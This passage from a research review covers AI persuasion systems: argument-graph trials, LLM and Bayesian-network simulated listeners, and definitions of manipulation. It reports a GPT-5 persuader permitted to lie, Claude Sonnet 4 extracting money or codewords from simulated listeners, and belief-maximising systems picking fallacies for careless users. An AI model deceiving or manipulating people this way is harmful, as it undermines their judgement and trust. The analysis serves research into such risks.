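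The published tests compare the two groups' final beliefs, which did not differ significantly (p = 0.986), but not the changes in belief. The shares of users who moved towards the goal can also be compared. The strategic system's share was 2.8 percentage points higher, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of random choice to about 15 points in favour of the strategic system. The strategic system could therefore be usefully better than random choice, no better, or worse.

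The p-values for all users appear to have another fault. The slider measures support for abolition, so a successful dialogue lowers the score of a user who wants to abolish the fee and raises the score of a user who wants to keep it. A test has to reverse the sign for one group before combining the two. With the random system, users who wanted abolition moved the intended way on average (p = 0.165). Among those who wanted to keep the fee, 64% moved the intended way and 24% moved the opposite way. Including this second group should have strengthened the evidence that the random system changed minds, but the p-value rose to 0.836. The tests probably did not reverse the signs, so successes in one group cancelled out successes in the other. With the signs corrected, the random system's result might also have been significant.

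Analysing the users who wanted abolition separately avoids this problem. Their average shift was 0.146 with the strategic system (p = 0.004) and 0.094 with random choice (p = 0.165). This is the best evidence for the strategic system, but each test still compares a group's average shift with zero rather than with the other group's. Among users who wanted to keep the fee, the average shift was larger with random choice (0.309) than with the strategic system (0.224).

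### Winning the argument without moving the user

Hadoux and colleagues call a dialogue *complete* if the system countered every objection the user raised and the user never chose to disagree for an unlisted reason. By Dung's test, the persuasion goal wins every such dialogue. Of the 181 users who had complete dialogues across the two systems, 96 moved towards the goal, 18 did not move, and 67 moved away from it. The average shift was 0.165 points with the strategic system and 0.203 with random choice, on a slider six points long.

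Part of the explanation is that the menus limited what users could express. The system showed a menu only when its argument had an attacker in the graph. If its last argument had none, the dialogue ended and counted as complete, and a user who thought that argument was false or irrelevant had no way to reject it. An argument might have no attacker simply because the researchers had not written the objection, as with the yoga classes recommended to Rachel.

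Users may also have had reasons that no menu listed. In 15% of dialogues with the strategic system and 18% with the random one, the user chose "disagree" and said none of the listed objections applied. The researchers conclude that their graphs needed more arguments. A longer list would help with objections that users can recognise, but not with general distrust of the system or a political commitment that does not depend on any single argument.

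Answering an objection also doesn't give a user a positive reason to change position. A student who opposes fees might tick the objection that fees are unfair and accept the system's reply, but still oppose fees because they leave students in debt. Dung's framework can't represent a belief that survives the loss of one of its reasons, because a defeated attacker no longer counts against the goal.

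The trial does not clearly show whether leaving objections unanswered made dialogues less persuasive. With random choice, the average shift was 0.203 in complete dialogues and 0.022 in incomplete ones. With the strategic system, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.165 and 0.152. These comparisons are weak because users partly determined which kind of dialogue they had. A user who rejects an argument for an unlisted reason makes the dialogue incomplete, and may also be harder to persuade.

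Hadoux and colleagues also found no link between the length of a dialogue and the change in belief, but their test could hardly have detected one. They sorted the changes into five categories, and the middle category covered changes from −1.2 to 1.2 points. At least 226 of the 245 users changed by less than one point, so nearly everyone fell into that category.

### Chatbots that choose by concerns

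Two other systems used concerns to choose their arguments, and both did better than a comparison system. *Comfort or safety?*, by Hadoux and colleagues, reports a trial of one of them with 100 participants, on the topic of commuting by bicycle. For each of the user's arguments, the system picked the counterargument whose concern the user was expected to care about most. Its dialogues were more persuasive than randomly generated ones.

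Chalaguine and Hunter (2020), in *A Persuasive Chatbot Using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, let users type their arguments instead of choosing from a menu. They crowdsourced more than 1,000 arguments about university fees rather than writing them themselves. When a user typed an argument, the chatbot matched it to the closest one in its graph and replied with a counterargument that seemed to address the same concern. Hadoux and colleagues report that the chatbot was more persuasive than a baseline system. Free text lets users say what they think, but if the match is wrong, the chatbot answers an objection the user did not make.

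These results make it plausible that matching arguments to users' concerns helps. They also make the weak result of the fees trial harder to explain, because that system used concerns too, along with a detailed model of belief. Its reward also depended on predicted belief, so errors in that prediction may have outweighed a good match on concerns. Its predictions of users' concerns may also have been poor. Hadoux and colleagues did not check whether users acted on the predicted preferences on this topic, and relied on checks from their earlier work on cycling and sport.

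All of these trials took place before large language models came to dominate the field. The systems chose from short prepared statements, and even the chatbot that accepted free text could reply only with an argument already in its graph. The average shifts in the fees trial are therefore a poor guide to how much a current language model can change someone's mind.

### What did the trials test?

The strategic system in the fees trial combined the survey of beliefs, the predicted concerns, a simulation of the user's replies, an update rule and a search. The random system had none of these. If the strategic system had clearly won, the trial would have shown that the combination worked, but not which part was responsible. Hadoux and colleagues suggest testing one system that uses only beliefs and another that uses only concerns.

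Both systems had to answer every objection in the user's first reply but could leave later ones unanswered. The random system left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of its dialogues, compared with 2% for the strategic system. Some of the strategic system's effect could therefore have come from answering more objections rather than from tailoring its answers to the user. A better comparison system would answer just as many objections but choose each answer at random.

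The concern-based trials come closer to testing the choice of arguments. In *Comfort or safety?*, the system modelled the user as a ranking of concerns and chose the counterargument that best matched it, so its success did not depend on a rule for updating beliefs. None of the final outcomes in these trials isolates the effect of the update rule.

The ratings in the flu-vaccine study are more informative about updating because they follow each person's beliefs from one statement to the next. All 36 people who agreed with B before reading that a mask is enough still agreed with it afterwards. This counts against Hunter's trusting rule, under which a listener accepts the new statement and their belief in B drops to zero. The result is consistent with the strict rule if these people already believed that flu spreads by touch, since that belief would block the new statement. But the participants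 were reading other people's arguments, and might have responded differently to a persuader who addressed them directly.

The results of the fees trial also cast doubt on the size of the belief changes that its update rule predicts. Suppose a user believes the goal to degree 0.2 and picks an objection they believe to degree 0.8. The system replies with an argument they believe to degree 0.7, and the dialogue ends. Under the published definition, belief in the objection falls to 0.24 and belief in the goal rises to 0.77. More generally, the rule implies that if a user has only one objection and believes the reply to it to a degree above 0.5, their belief in the goal will also end above 0.5, however strongly they opposed it at the start. In the trial, the strategic system's average shift was 0.027 on the same scale from 0 to 1, and only nine of its 126 users moved towards the goal by a full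 slider point or more.

The small shifts do not refute the rule, because it predicts little or no recovery for users who disbelieved the replies. Hadoux and colleagues asked users only about the goal, since more questions might have made them lose interest. The shifts could therefore mean that most users rejected what the system told them, or that they accepted it but kept their opinion about fees.

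## Simulated listeners built from language models and Bayesian networks

The fees trial had usable results from 245 people but did not detect a difference between two persuasion systems. A researcher who wants to compare dozens of persuaders, or train one on thousands of practice dialogues, can't recruit enough people. Many researchers therefore use software to simulate the listener. Hadoux and colleagues used a simple form of simulation, in which their search drew each simulated user's beliefs from survey curves. Newer simulations ask a language model to play a person with a given background and opinion, and the model replies in free text. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reasons for using such listeners, which are available in any number and reduce the need for human dialogue data. It also lists their known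 problems: bias, behaviour that drifts during a dialogue, and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

A persuader trained on simulated listeners can learn tactics that don't work on people if the simulations respond differently from people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that its trained persuader also worked on simulated listeners it had not encountered in training, but those listeners were also language models. *MIMESIS* (2026), which tests its agents on a panel of nine simulated users, warns that language models from different families may share biases.

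Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, ran the same persuaders on both kinds of listener. The persuader plays an emergency operator who has to convince residents to leave their homes before a wildfire arrives. The researchers compared a language model without examples, a language model that looks up examples from earlier dialogues, and their own method, DiPS, which chooses a persuasion style at each turn. The residents were either language models or people playing a role. These are the average success rates across nine residents:

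| Persuader | Simulated residents | People playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 81% | 74% |
| Looks up examples | 78% | 68% |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% |
| All three | 74% | 74% |

The simulation matched the overall success rate, but it ranked DiPS last, while DiPS had the most successes with people. DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 dialogues with people, against 42 for the model without examples, so the samples are too small to show that it is the best method. Still, a developer who had only the simulated results would probably have dropped DiPS.

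*Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* compared human and language-model persuaders, and the results also depended on the listener. In its first experiment, the listener was a bot that made only rational inferences. Language models did very well when they could see the bot's beliefs and preferences, but worse than chance when they had to find these out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the listeners were people, the language models beat the human persuaders in every condition.

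### How plain language models change their minds

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated listeners with the individuals they were supposed to copy. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated a claim on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments about it and rated it again. The topics were a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then played each participant. The models received the person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments.

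Five of the six models showed no clear bias towards either side in the final opinions. For individuals, the average error was between 0.64 and 0.90 of a point. The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps, and they gave too few extreme answers. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with the participants' rankings (between −0.04 and 0.02). The poor rankings matter most for choosing posits, because a simulator can get the average shift right and still be useless for deciding which argument to state.

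The models also depended heavily on the starting opinion. When they had to guess it from the other details, all six got both the starting and the final opinions wrong. Pohl and colleagues tested three of the models without the demographic and personality details, which made no consistent difference. These results support measuring beliefs directly, as the tuition-fee survey did, instead of inferring them from who the user is. This dependence on the starting opinion also creates a problem for long dialogues, which Pohl and colleagues call *simulation drift*. Each simulated opinion becomes the starting point for the next turn, so the simulation gradually loses the real data it needs. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, found a related fault in simulated political supporters, who resembled each other more than real supporters of the same party do.

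Telling a simulated listener to be stubborn can make its replies biased and repetitive. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) tried this for charity appeals and dropped it for that reason.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected real changes of mind from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. They gathered 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the poster's view and one to the same post that had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. The models were correct about 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, were between 0.079 and 0.178.

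The wording of the task changed the kind of error the model made. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it expected 17% of those replies to succeed, but it also expected 76% of the successful replies to fail. Real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply used vocabulary that was not in their post, while the models favoured replies with vocabulary closer to the post's.

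These scores may make the models look worse than they are. The models had no information about the poster beyond the post, and Chen and colleagues did not test how well other people could predict the poster's reaction. Some replies marked as failures may also have persuaded the poster later in the exchange. But the models agreed with each other more than with the posters, which suggests that they share patterns of judgement that people don't have.

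### Bayesian networks

A simulated listener can instead have an explicit belief state that changes by a fixed rule, while the language model is used only for the conversation. The belief state needs to be smaller than a full probability distribution but keep the links between beliefs, which are lost if each argument has only a single number.

A *Bayesian network* is a set of statements joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each statement has a table with its probability for every combination of truth values of its *parents*, the statements with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete case:

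$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

In an argument graph an arrow means attack or support, whereas here it means only that one belief bears on another, and the table shows in which direction and how strongly. Take the proposition T, "Social media are making people stupid", with two parents:

- F: Constant use of social media feeds shortens attention spans.
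- L: Lessons in digital literacy undo the harm.

Suppose a listener believes F to degree 0.3 and L to degree 0.5, and the table for T contains these invented numbers:

| F | L | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 |
| True | False | 0.9 |
| False | True | 0.1 |
| False | False | 0.3 |

T has probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 if F is true and 0.2 if F is false, so the listener's belief in T is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35. Inference also works against the arrows. If the listener says they accept T, conditioning on T raises the estimate of F from 0.30 to 0.21/0.35 = 0.60.

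The saving is trivial with three statements, but it grows quickly with more. A network for the 106 tuition-fee arguments would need at most 106 × 8 = 848 numbers if no argument had more than three parents, whereas a full distribution over the same arguments is too large to store.

Linked beliefs also explain why the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. *Change my view* points out that this can happen to two rational Bayesians if their background beliefs differ. For example, when a newspaper reports a claim, a reader who trusts the newspaper believes the claim more, while a reader who thinks the newspaper is usually wrong believes it less.

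### Asking for beliefs after every turn

To build a simulated listener and compare it with people, researchers need to know how beliefs change during a dialogue. Moore's team built PersuasionTrace, an online platform where the listener rates a proposition from 0 to 100 before the dialogue, after every message from the persuader and at the end. The persuader was GPT-5, which argued against whichever side the participant favoured. Its instructions limited it to 300 characters per message and allowed it to lie.

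The team analysed 255 rounds, each with a different participant in the United States. In 106 of them, the proposition concerned a real decision in the participant's life, such as whether to leave a job. Another 84 were about the claim that social media are making people stupid, 32 used standard debating topics, and 24 took place by voice. The remaining nine formed the control group, in which the conversation was unrelated to the proposition. Beliefs moved significantly further towards the persuader's side in the personal, standard and voice groups than in the control group, although the small size of the control group limits the comparison.

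Moore's team grouped the 84 rounds about social media by their pattern of change. One group of 44 people hardly moved, with an average shift of 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40 shifted by 0.437 on average. Most of their movement came early, and they then moved part of the way back. The clustering method always produces as many groups as researchers request, here two, so it would have produced two even if people varied smoothly. The team accept that the groups differ mainly in how much people moved.

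Several of the update rules have trouble explaining the partial return. The persuader argued for only one side, and under refinement or the strict rule such a persuader can't lower belief in its own goal. Delegated updates can produce a rise and then a fall if the effect value turns negative, as with the student who tired of hearing about junk food. But the return could also result from how belief was measured, because people who have to report their belief after every message may try to look consistent.

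### How the simulator updates a belief

Moore's team built a network for each of 27 debating topics, with an average of 3.45 beliefs besides the proposition. One language model wrote the beliefs and drew the arrows. A second estimated how likely a randomly chosen American adult would be to give each combination of true and false answers. The probability tables came from those estimates, without any survey of real people.

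At each turn, the simulator carries out three steps:

1. *Split the message into claims.* A language model picks out up to five claims. For each one, it scores how relevant the claim is to particular beliefs or arrows in the network, how far it supports the persuader's side, and how much it appeals to reason, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. *Update the network.* A formula turns the scores into a likelihood ratio, which changes the probabilities.
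3. *Write the reply.* A language model answers in character, using the new beliefs and the conversation so far.

The formula in the second step first combines a claim's relevance $r$, from 0 to 1, with its force $\phi$, which depends on how well its style of appeal suits this listener. Some simulated listeners respond only to reasoning, some only to emotion and some only to authority. It then puts the support score $p$ on a scale from −1 to 1:

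$$f = \frac{\phi}{3}\,r, \qquad u = 2(p - 0.5)$$

The likelihood ratio is

$$LR = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\ 1/(1 + f|u|) & \text{if } u < 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } u = 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the persuader supports T and argues that heavy users of social media struggle to finish a book. The claim has a relevance of 0.8 to F, a force of 2 and a support score of 0.9. Then $f$ is about 0.53, $u$ is 0.8 and the ratio is about 1.43. The listener's odds on F rise from 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.43 to about 0.61, so belief in F rises from 0.30 to about 0.38. Using the table above, this raises belief in T from 0.35 to 0.39.

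The update is Bayesian in that the simulator multiplies odds by a ratio, rescales the probabilities and carries the change through the network consistently. But the ratio comes from a language model's scores and a formula that the designers chose, not from estimates of the two probabilities that a true likelihood ratio compares. The designers don't state the scale of $\phi$. The formula divides it by 3, which suggests a maximum of 3, in which case one claim could at most double or halve the odds.

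The formula removes the need to explain where $k$ comes from, but the source of the scores now needs explaining. It also leaves out the listener's reasoning about the persuader's motives. A claim with any support for the persuader's side has a ratio of at least 1, so a weak argument can't backfire as it did in the Stick Contest. For the same reason, the formula doesn't explain the partial return seen in people, unless the language model scores some of the persuader's own claims as evidence against the persuader's side.

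### Testing the simulator

Moore's team compared the network simulator with a plain language model and with one that had no update formula but was prompted with a description of the network.

| Test | Network simulator | Plain language model | Model with network in prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged human-likeness, 0 to 100 | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Replay error | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.151 |
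| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | Not measured |
| Extra movement under bare repetition | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | Not measured |

The language model GPT-5.4 judged how human-like the rounds were, and a smaller version of the same model wrote the network simulator's replies. GPT-5.4 read 50 rounds of each kind, including the belief reports. The simulator scored slightly above real people, which shows that it matches what GPT-5.4 rates as human-like, but this may differ from how people behave. The sample of 50 human rounds is also doubtful, because the group it came from has only 32.

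The replay test compares the simulators with the 84 people who discussed social media and rated the related beliefs before and after the dialogue. Each simulator started from one person's beliefs and went through a new dialogue. Its error score measured how far its final beliefs and changes in belief were from that person's. The three simulators' scores were too close to rank, and Moore's team treat the result as a pilot. All three came closer than other people with similar starting beliefs did, but this is limited evidence of accuracy. People vary, so a forecast near the average is often closer to a given person than another individual's answer is.

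The last two rows of the table show clearer faults in the plain models. When the model with the network in its prompt started almost certain that felons should not regain the vote, the persuader moved its belief by 0.92. When it started almost certain that they should, the persuader's opposing argument did not move its belief at all.

In the repetition test, a "naive" persuader only restated its position at every turn, in the form "This proposition is true". Such repetition moved the plain model's belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved the model's belief from 0.027 to 0.030, while repetition moved it to 0.92. No human participants heard the naive persuader, so the test relies on the plausible assumption that blunt repetition would move people less than argument does.

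The network simulator's resistance is largely built in. The language model is instructed not to count a mere assertion as an appeal to reason, so bare repetition should have little force, but repeating a claim with some reasoning behind it can still raise belief. If the persuader repeated the claim about unfinished books three times and the language model scored it the same way each time, belief in F would rise from 0.30 to 0.55, although a Bayesian would learn nothing from the repeats.

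These differences change which persuader looks best. Moore's team tested five recent language models and the naive persuader on all three simulators. The naive persuader ranked second of six with the plain model, first with the model that had the network in its prompt, and last with the network simulator. The team did not run the same comparison with people, so the correct ranking is unknown.

Even if the network simulator is the best of the three, it needs a new network for every topic. It also assumes that the same few beliefs matter to everyone, so it can miss a listener's real objection, as the argument graph did with Rachel.

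### Giving the listener a formula to follow

A simpler method is to put the update rule in the language model's prompt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tests this in courtroom games where a prosecutor reveals evidence in three rounds and a language model plays the court. Some prompts tell the court to follow Bayes' theorem. Others describe a biased rule, such as moving only part of the way to the Bayesian belief, like the conservative judge described earlier.

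The most flexible of these rules comes from the economist David Grether, who proposed it in 1980. It raises the two parts of Bayes' theorem to separate powers:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta} \times (\text{old odds})^{\alpha}$$

If both powers are 1, this is Bayes' theorem. Suppose a listener believes a claim to degree 0.2, so that the old odds are 1 to 4, and hears evidence with a ratio of 4:

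| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | New belief | Kind of listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Bayesian |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Makes too little of the evidence |
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | Makes too much of the evidence |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | Gives too little weight to the starting belief |

Worthless evidence, with a ratio of 1, would still raise the last listener's belief from 0.2 to 0.33, because an $\alpha$ below 1 pulls every belief towards 0.5. If belief starts at 0.5, as in these games, $\alpha$ has no effect on the first update, since odds of 1 raised to any power are still 1.

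The evidence comes from the *Proceedings of the Old Bailey*, which record nearly 200,000 trials at London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. In one trial from 1800, Ann Griffiths testified that George Gowens had knocked her down and torn a banknote from her hand. A court officer testified that she had been too drunk to attend a hearing that evening, and the jury acquitted Gowens. A language model divided transcripts like this into pieces of evidence and rated how strongly each one pointed to guilt or innocence. Crowdworkers checked 435 pieces and changed 229. Their ratings correlated with the model's at about 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence, but the crowdworkers started from the model's ratings, which probably increased the agreement.

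Large models changed their verdicts roughly as each rule suggests, while small ones often didn't follow the instructions. With the strongest evidence first, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after one round under the Bayesian prompt, but in only 26% when the prompt told it to move its belief halfway. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, fell only from 47% to 41%. The halfway rule alone can't explain the size of GPT-5's drop. A belief that starts at 0.5 ends up on the same side of 0.5 whether it makes the full Bayesian update or half of it, so a model that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not should give the same verdicts under both prompts. GPT-5 probably required more certainty than that to convict. The models' verdicts also depended on the order of the evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' theorem.

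The researchers then trained three small models, rewarding them for reporting the belief that the assigned formula gives. On rules with parameter values outside the training range, the training reduced the average error by about a quarter, to between 0.17 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is still more than twice the change in belief in the worked example about attention spans.

A simulated listener that follows a formula accurately is realistic only if people follow the formula too. To test this, the researchers took 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions and estimated the $\alpha$, $\beta$ and conviction threshold that best fitted each session's verdicts. They then asked seven language models to decide the cases in ten of the sessions, using either these numbers or a description of a judge's character. Five of the models matched the real verdicts more often with the numbers than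 with the description, by 5 to 9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, rose from 71% to 80%. The two Llama models did slightly worse with the numbers.

However, the researchers estimated the numbers from the verdicts of those same sessions, so the test does not show that the rule can predict new decisions. The verdicts also show only whether a court convicted, not how strongly anyone believed the defendant was guilty. And a session contains many trials, often with juries, so its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may not describe any one person.

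The rules are still useful for finding weaknesses that tests with a single type of listener would miss. In two further games, a persuader tries to get money out of another player or trick them into saying a codeword. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to listeners that followed Bayes' theorem, but it often succeeded against listeners that followed Grether's rule.

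## When persuasion guided by a belief model is manipulation

A persuader can use a good model of a listener to find and exploit weaknesses in the listener's judgement, but a system that helps people stop smoking uses the same kind of model to choose its arguments. Whether the method counts as manipulation depends on the definition, and researchers use several.

### Manipulation, deception and coercion

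El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use "persuasion" for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into *rational persuasion* and *manipulation*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. One conversation can contain both, as when a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and then shames a client about their body.

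*Coercion* removes a person's options without impairing their judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one, which the person then rationally picks. An employer who threatened to dismiss anyone who skipped an exercise class would coerce the staff without misleading them.

*Deception* is trying to make someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, because a guilt trip can manipulate someone without giving them a false belief. Neither deception nor manipulation requires a false statement. For example, a person who wants to keep somebody off a plane can tell them about recent crashes that really happened.

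Distinguishing manipulation from ordinary persuasion is harder. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser et al., 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weak points in a person's decision-making. Carroll and colleagues agree that manipulation probably has to be covert. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully accepts it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't accept it.

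Yet people often manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists nagging, guilt trips and threats to sulk among common manipulative tactics, all of which the target usually notices. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, therefore treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in such cases.

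Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This *Mistake Account* doesn't depend on secrecy. A guilt trip would qualify if it made someone feel guiltier than they should.

This definition needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. Noggle's 1996 version used the manipulator's own standard, so a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails.

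### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, without settling on one definition: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives and intent are hard to establish for most AI systems but easy for one that plans with a belief model. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward, and here the reward includes the user's predicted belief. It has intent, in their sense, if its behaviour comes from planning how to affect some objective, as it does in a tree search.

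One test of intent is whether the system had alternatives and chose the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. The designers of the tuition-fee system wrote that model down, but researchers applying the test to a language model would have to extract it from the network's internals. For doubtful cases, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes looking instead at the intentions of the designers or users, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects.

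Every persuasion system has an incentive and an intent to change beliefs. Software that chooses maths exercises to help students learn may have both too, so only covertness and harm can distinguish manipulation from teaching.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by the outcome of persuasion and harm caused by the process. Suppose a system uses good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person then develops an eating disorder. The outcome is harmful although the process was not. If a system instead uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting, the process harms the smoker's control over their decision, even if they live longer as a result.

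Outcomes are hard to judge in advance. For example, advice to count calories can help one person and injure another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues therefore focus on the process of persuasion. Many philosophers regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong, but Cohen (2025) argues that it is often morally bad without being inherently so. If he is right, showing that a system manipulates people isn't enough to show that the manipulation is wrong.

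### Does choosing arguments by predicted belief amount to manipulation?

The argument that it does can be set out in four premises:

1. The system chooses its arguments by how much they are likely to raise the user's belief in the goal.
2. That criterion takes no account of whether an argument is true or gives this user a good reason.
3. Influence chosen by such a criterion bypasses or exploits the user's judgement.
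4. Influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement is manipulation.

It follows that the system manipulates its users.

Premise 1 is roughly right. Some systems also use the user's concerns or utility, and the cycling system used only concerns, but none of these criteria measures truth.

Premise 2 describes the search correctly but leaves out the designers and the listener. Designers can keep false arguments out of the graph, so that truth matters before the search begins. The listener can also act as a filter. Suppose a system has one sound argument and one fallacy for the same goal, and that they would raise belief by these invented amounts:

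| | Sound argument | Fallacy | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful listener | 0.20 | 0 | Sound argument |
| Careless listener | 0.10 | 0.25 | Fallacy |

The system applies the same criterion to both listeners, but the careful one gets a good reason because only a good reason persuades them. The careless listener gets the fallacy only because the user model is accurate enough for the system to tell the two apart. If it couldn't, and both kinds of listener were equally common, it would give everyone the sound argument, which raises belief by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.125 for the fallacy.

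Premise 3 is the weakest. Whether an argument bypasses or exploits a listener's judgement depends on what happens in the listener's mind, not on how the persuader chose the argument. The careful listener judged the sound argument on its merits, regardless of why the system chose it.

Doctors also choose arguments to suit their listeners. A doctor might talk about second-hand smoke to a smoker with a new baby and about lung capacity to a smoker who runs, partly because those arguments are the most likely to work. This is not manipulation if the reasons are true and matter to the patient, and the patient can question them. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

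El-Sayed and colleagues go further and say a persuader can have a responsibility to fit rational arguments to the listener. Someone with a history of burnout, for example, should hear the reasons for taking a break. Arguments in technical language that the listener can't follow would be closer to manipulation than to rational persuasion.

The comparison with doctors justifies selecting arguments, but not every way of selecting them. An honest doctor would stop using an argument after learning it was false, however well it worked, whereas a search for the highest predicted belief would keep choosing it.

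Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers doctors an ambiguous case. Patients can expect a doctor to concentrate on the science, but because medical ethics requires informed consent, they may also expect to hear anything they would find relevant. A doctor who hides a rare side effect to avoid scaring a patient might therefore be manipulating them.

Premise 4 is also too simple. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have seriously weakened accounts that define manipulation as bypassing rationality. A swindler, for instance, may manipulate a victim who reasons well from false premises. Other influence bypasses reasoning without clearly being manipulative, such as the graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking that Carroll and colleagues mention, which tell smokers nothing new.

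A defender of the argument could drop the claim about the listener's judgement and say instead that the persuader is at fault. Carroll and colleagues cite Baron, who holds that a manipulator need only intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how. A persuader whose reward has no term for truth seems reckless in this way. But then one of two word-for-word identical dialogues could be manipulative and the other not, and the careful listener would have been manipulated despite hearing only a sound argument.

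The argument does support the weaker conclusion that a system that chooses only by predicted belief has no safeguard against manipulation. It will manipulate whenever its model predicts that doing so will raise belief more than honest argument would.

### Cases that divide the definitions

Breakey's main example is a conversation about abortion. Anna knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her pro-choice position. She leaves them out because she thinks they would mislead him. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*. The persuader sincerely believes the conclusion and suppresses true evidence for fear that it will mislead the listener, who has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Bob thinks Anna's account is frank and hasn't agreed to a selective one. He may also abandon his new belief when he comes across the missing facts.

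Whether Anna manipulates Bob under the Mistake Account depends on whose standard defines a mistake. She is saving Bob from a mistake by her own standard, but she may be causing one by his, because he becomes more confident than he would be if he had all the evidence he considers relevant.

Breakey allows persuaders to put their best evidence first and to leave things out when time is short. Designers of persuasion systems could often claim this excuse, since their dialogues have to be brief. But the excuse covers only what is left out for lack of time, and a search that maximises belief leaves out an argument because of how it would affect the listener's belief.

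If the missing counterargument is decisive and the persuader knows it, the persuader can't sincerely regard the conclusion as justified. This happens in the planning example from Black and colleagues, where the best strategy depends on one listener never hearing *a*, which the persuader itself believes. All the beliefs the persuader can state, taken together, don't establish the goal, so this listener reaches a conclusion that the persuader's own beliefs don't support.

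A persuader may also use an argument that it disbelieves but the listener finds compelling. An argument graph doesn't record what the persuader believes, so in practice it is the system's designers who disbelieve the argument. Suppose they think homeopathy is worthless but include the argument that it must have some merit because it has lasted so long. Although the premise is true, they are still deceiving the listener, because they are trying to produce a belief they think is false.

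It is less clear whether designers are manipulating a listener when they use a bad argument for a conclusion they accept, for example that a vaccine is safe because a famous footballer has had it. The Mistake Account still applies because they lead the listener to the conclusion by faulty reasoning, even though they aren't trying to make anyone believe something false.

However, persuaders don't have to share every premise of the arguments they use. A doctor with no religion can tell a religious patient that the patient's church approves of vaccination. The approval is a reason for the patient, though not for the doctor, and the patient can check it. The doctor would be manipulating the patient if he or she pretended to share the faith.

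A system can manipulate a user through the timing of an argument, even if the wording stays the same. El-Sayed and colleagues list timing among the things that affect how susceptible people are to persuasion. An app might avoid suggesting the gym on a hot afternoon because a tired user would resent it, which is ordinary tact. Another app might send its argument at midnight because the user will be too tired to think of objections. The second app neither deceives nor coerces, but it is manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition because it secretly exploits a weak point in the user's decision-making. One way to detect this is to ask the user again after a night's sleep.

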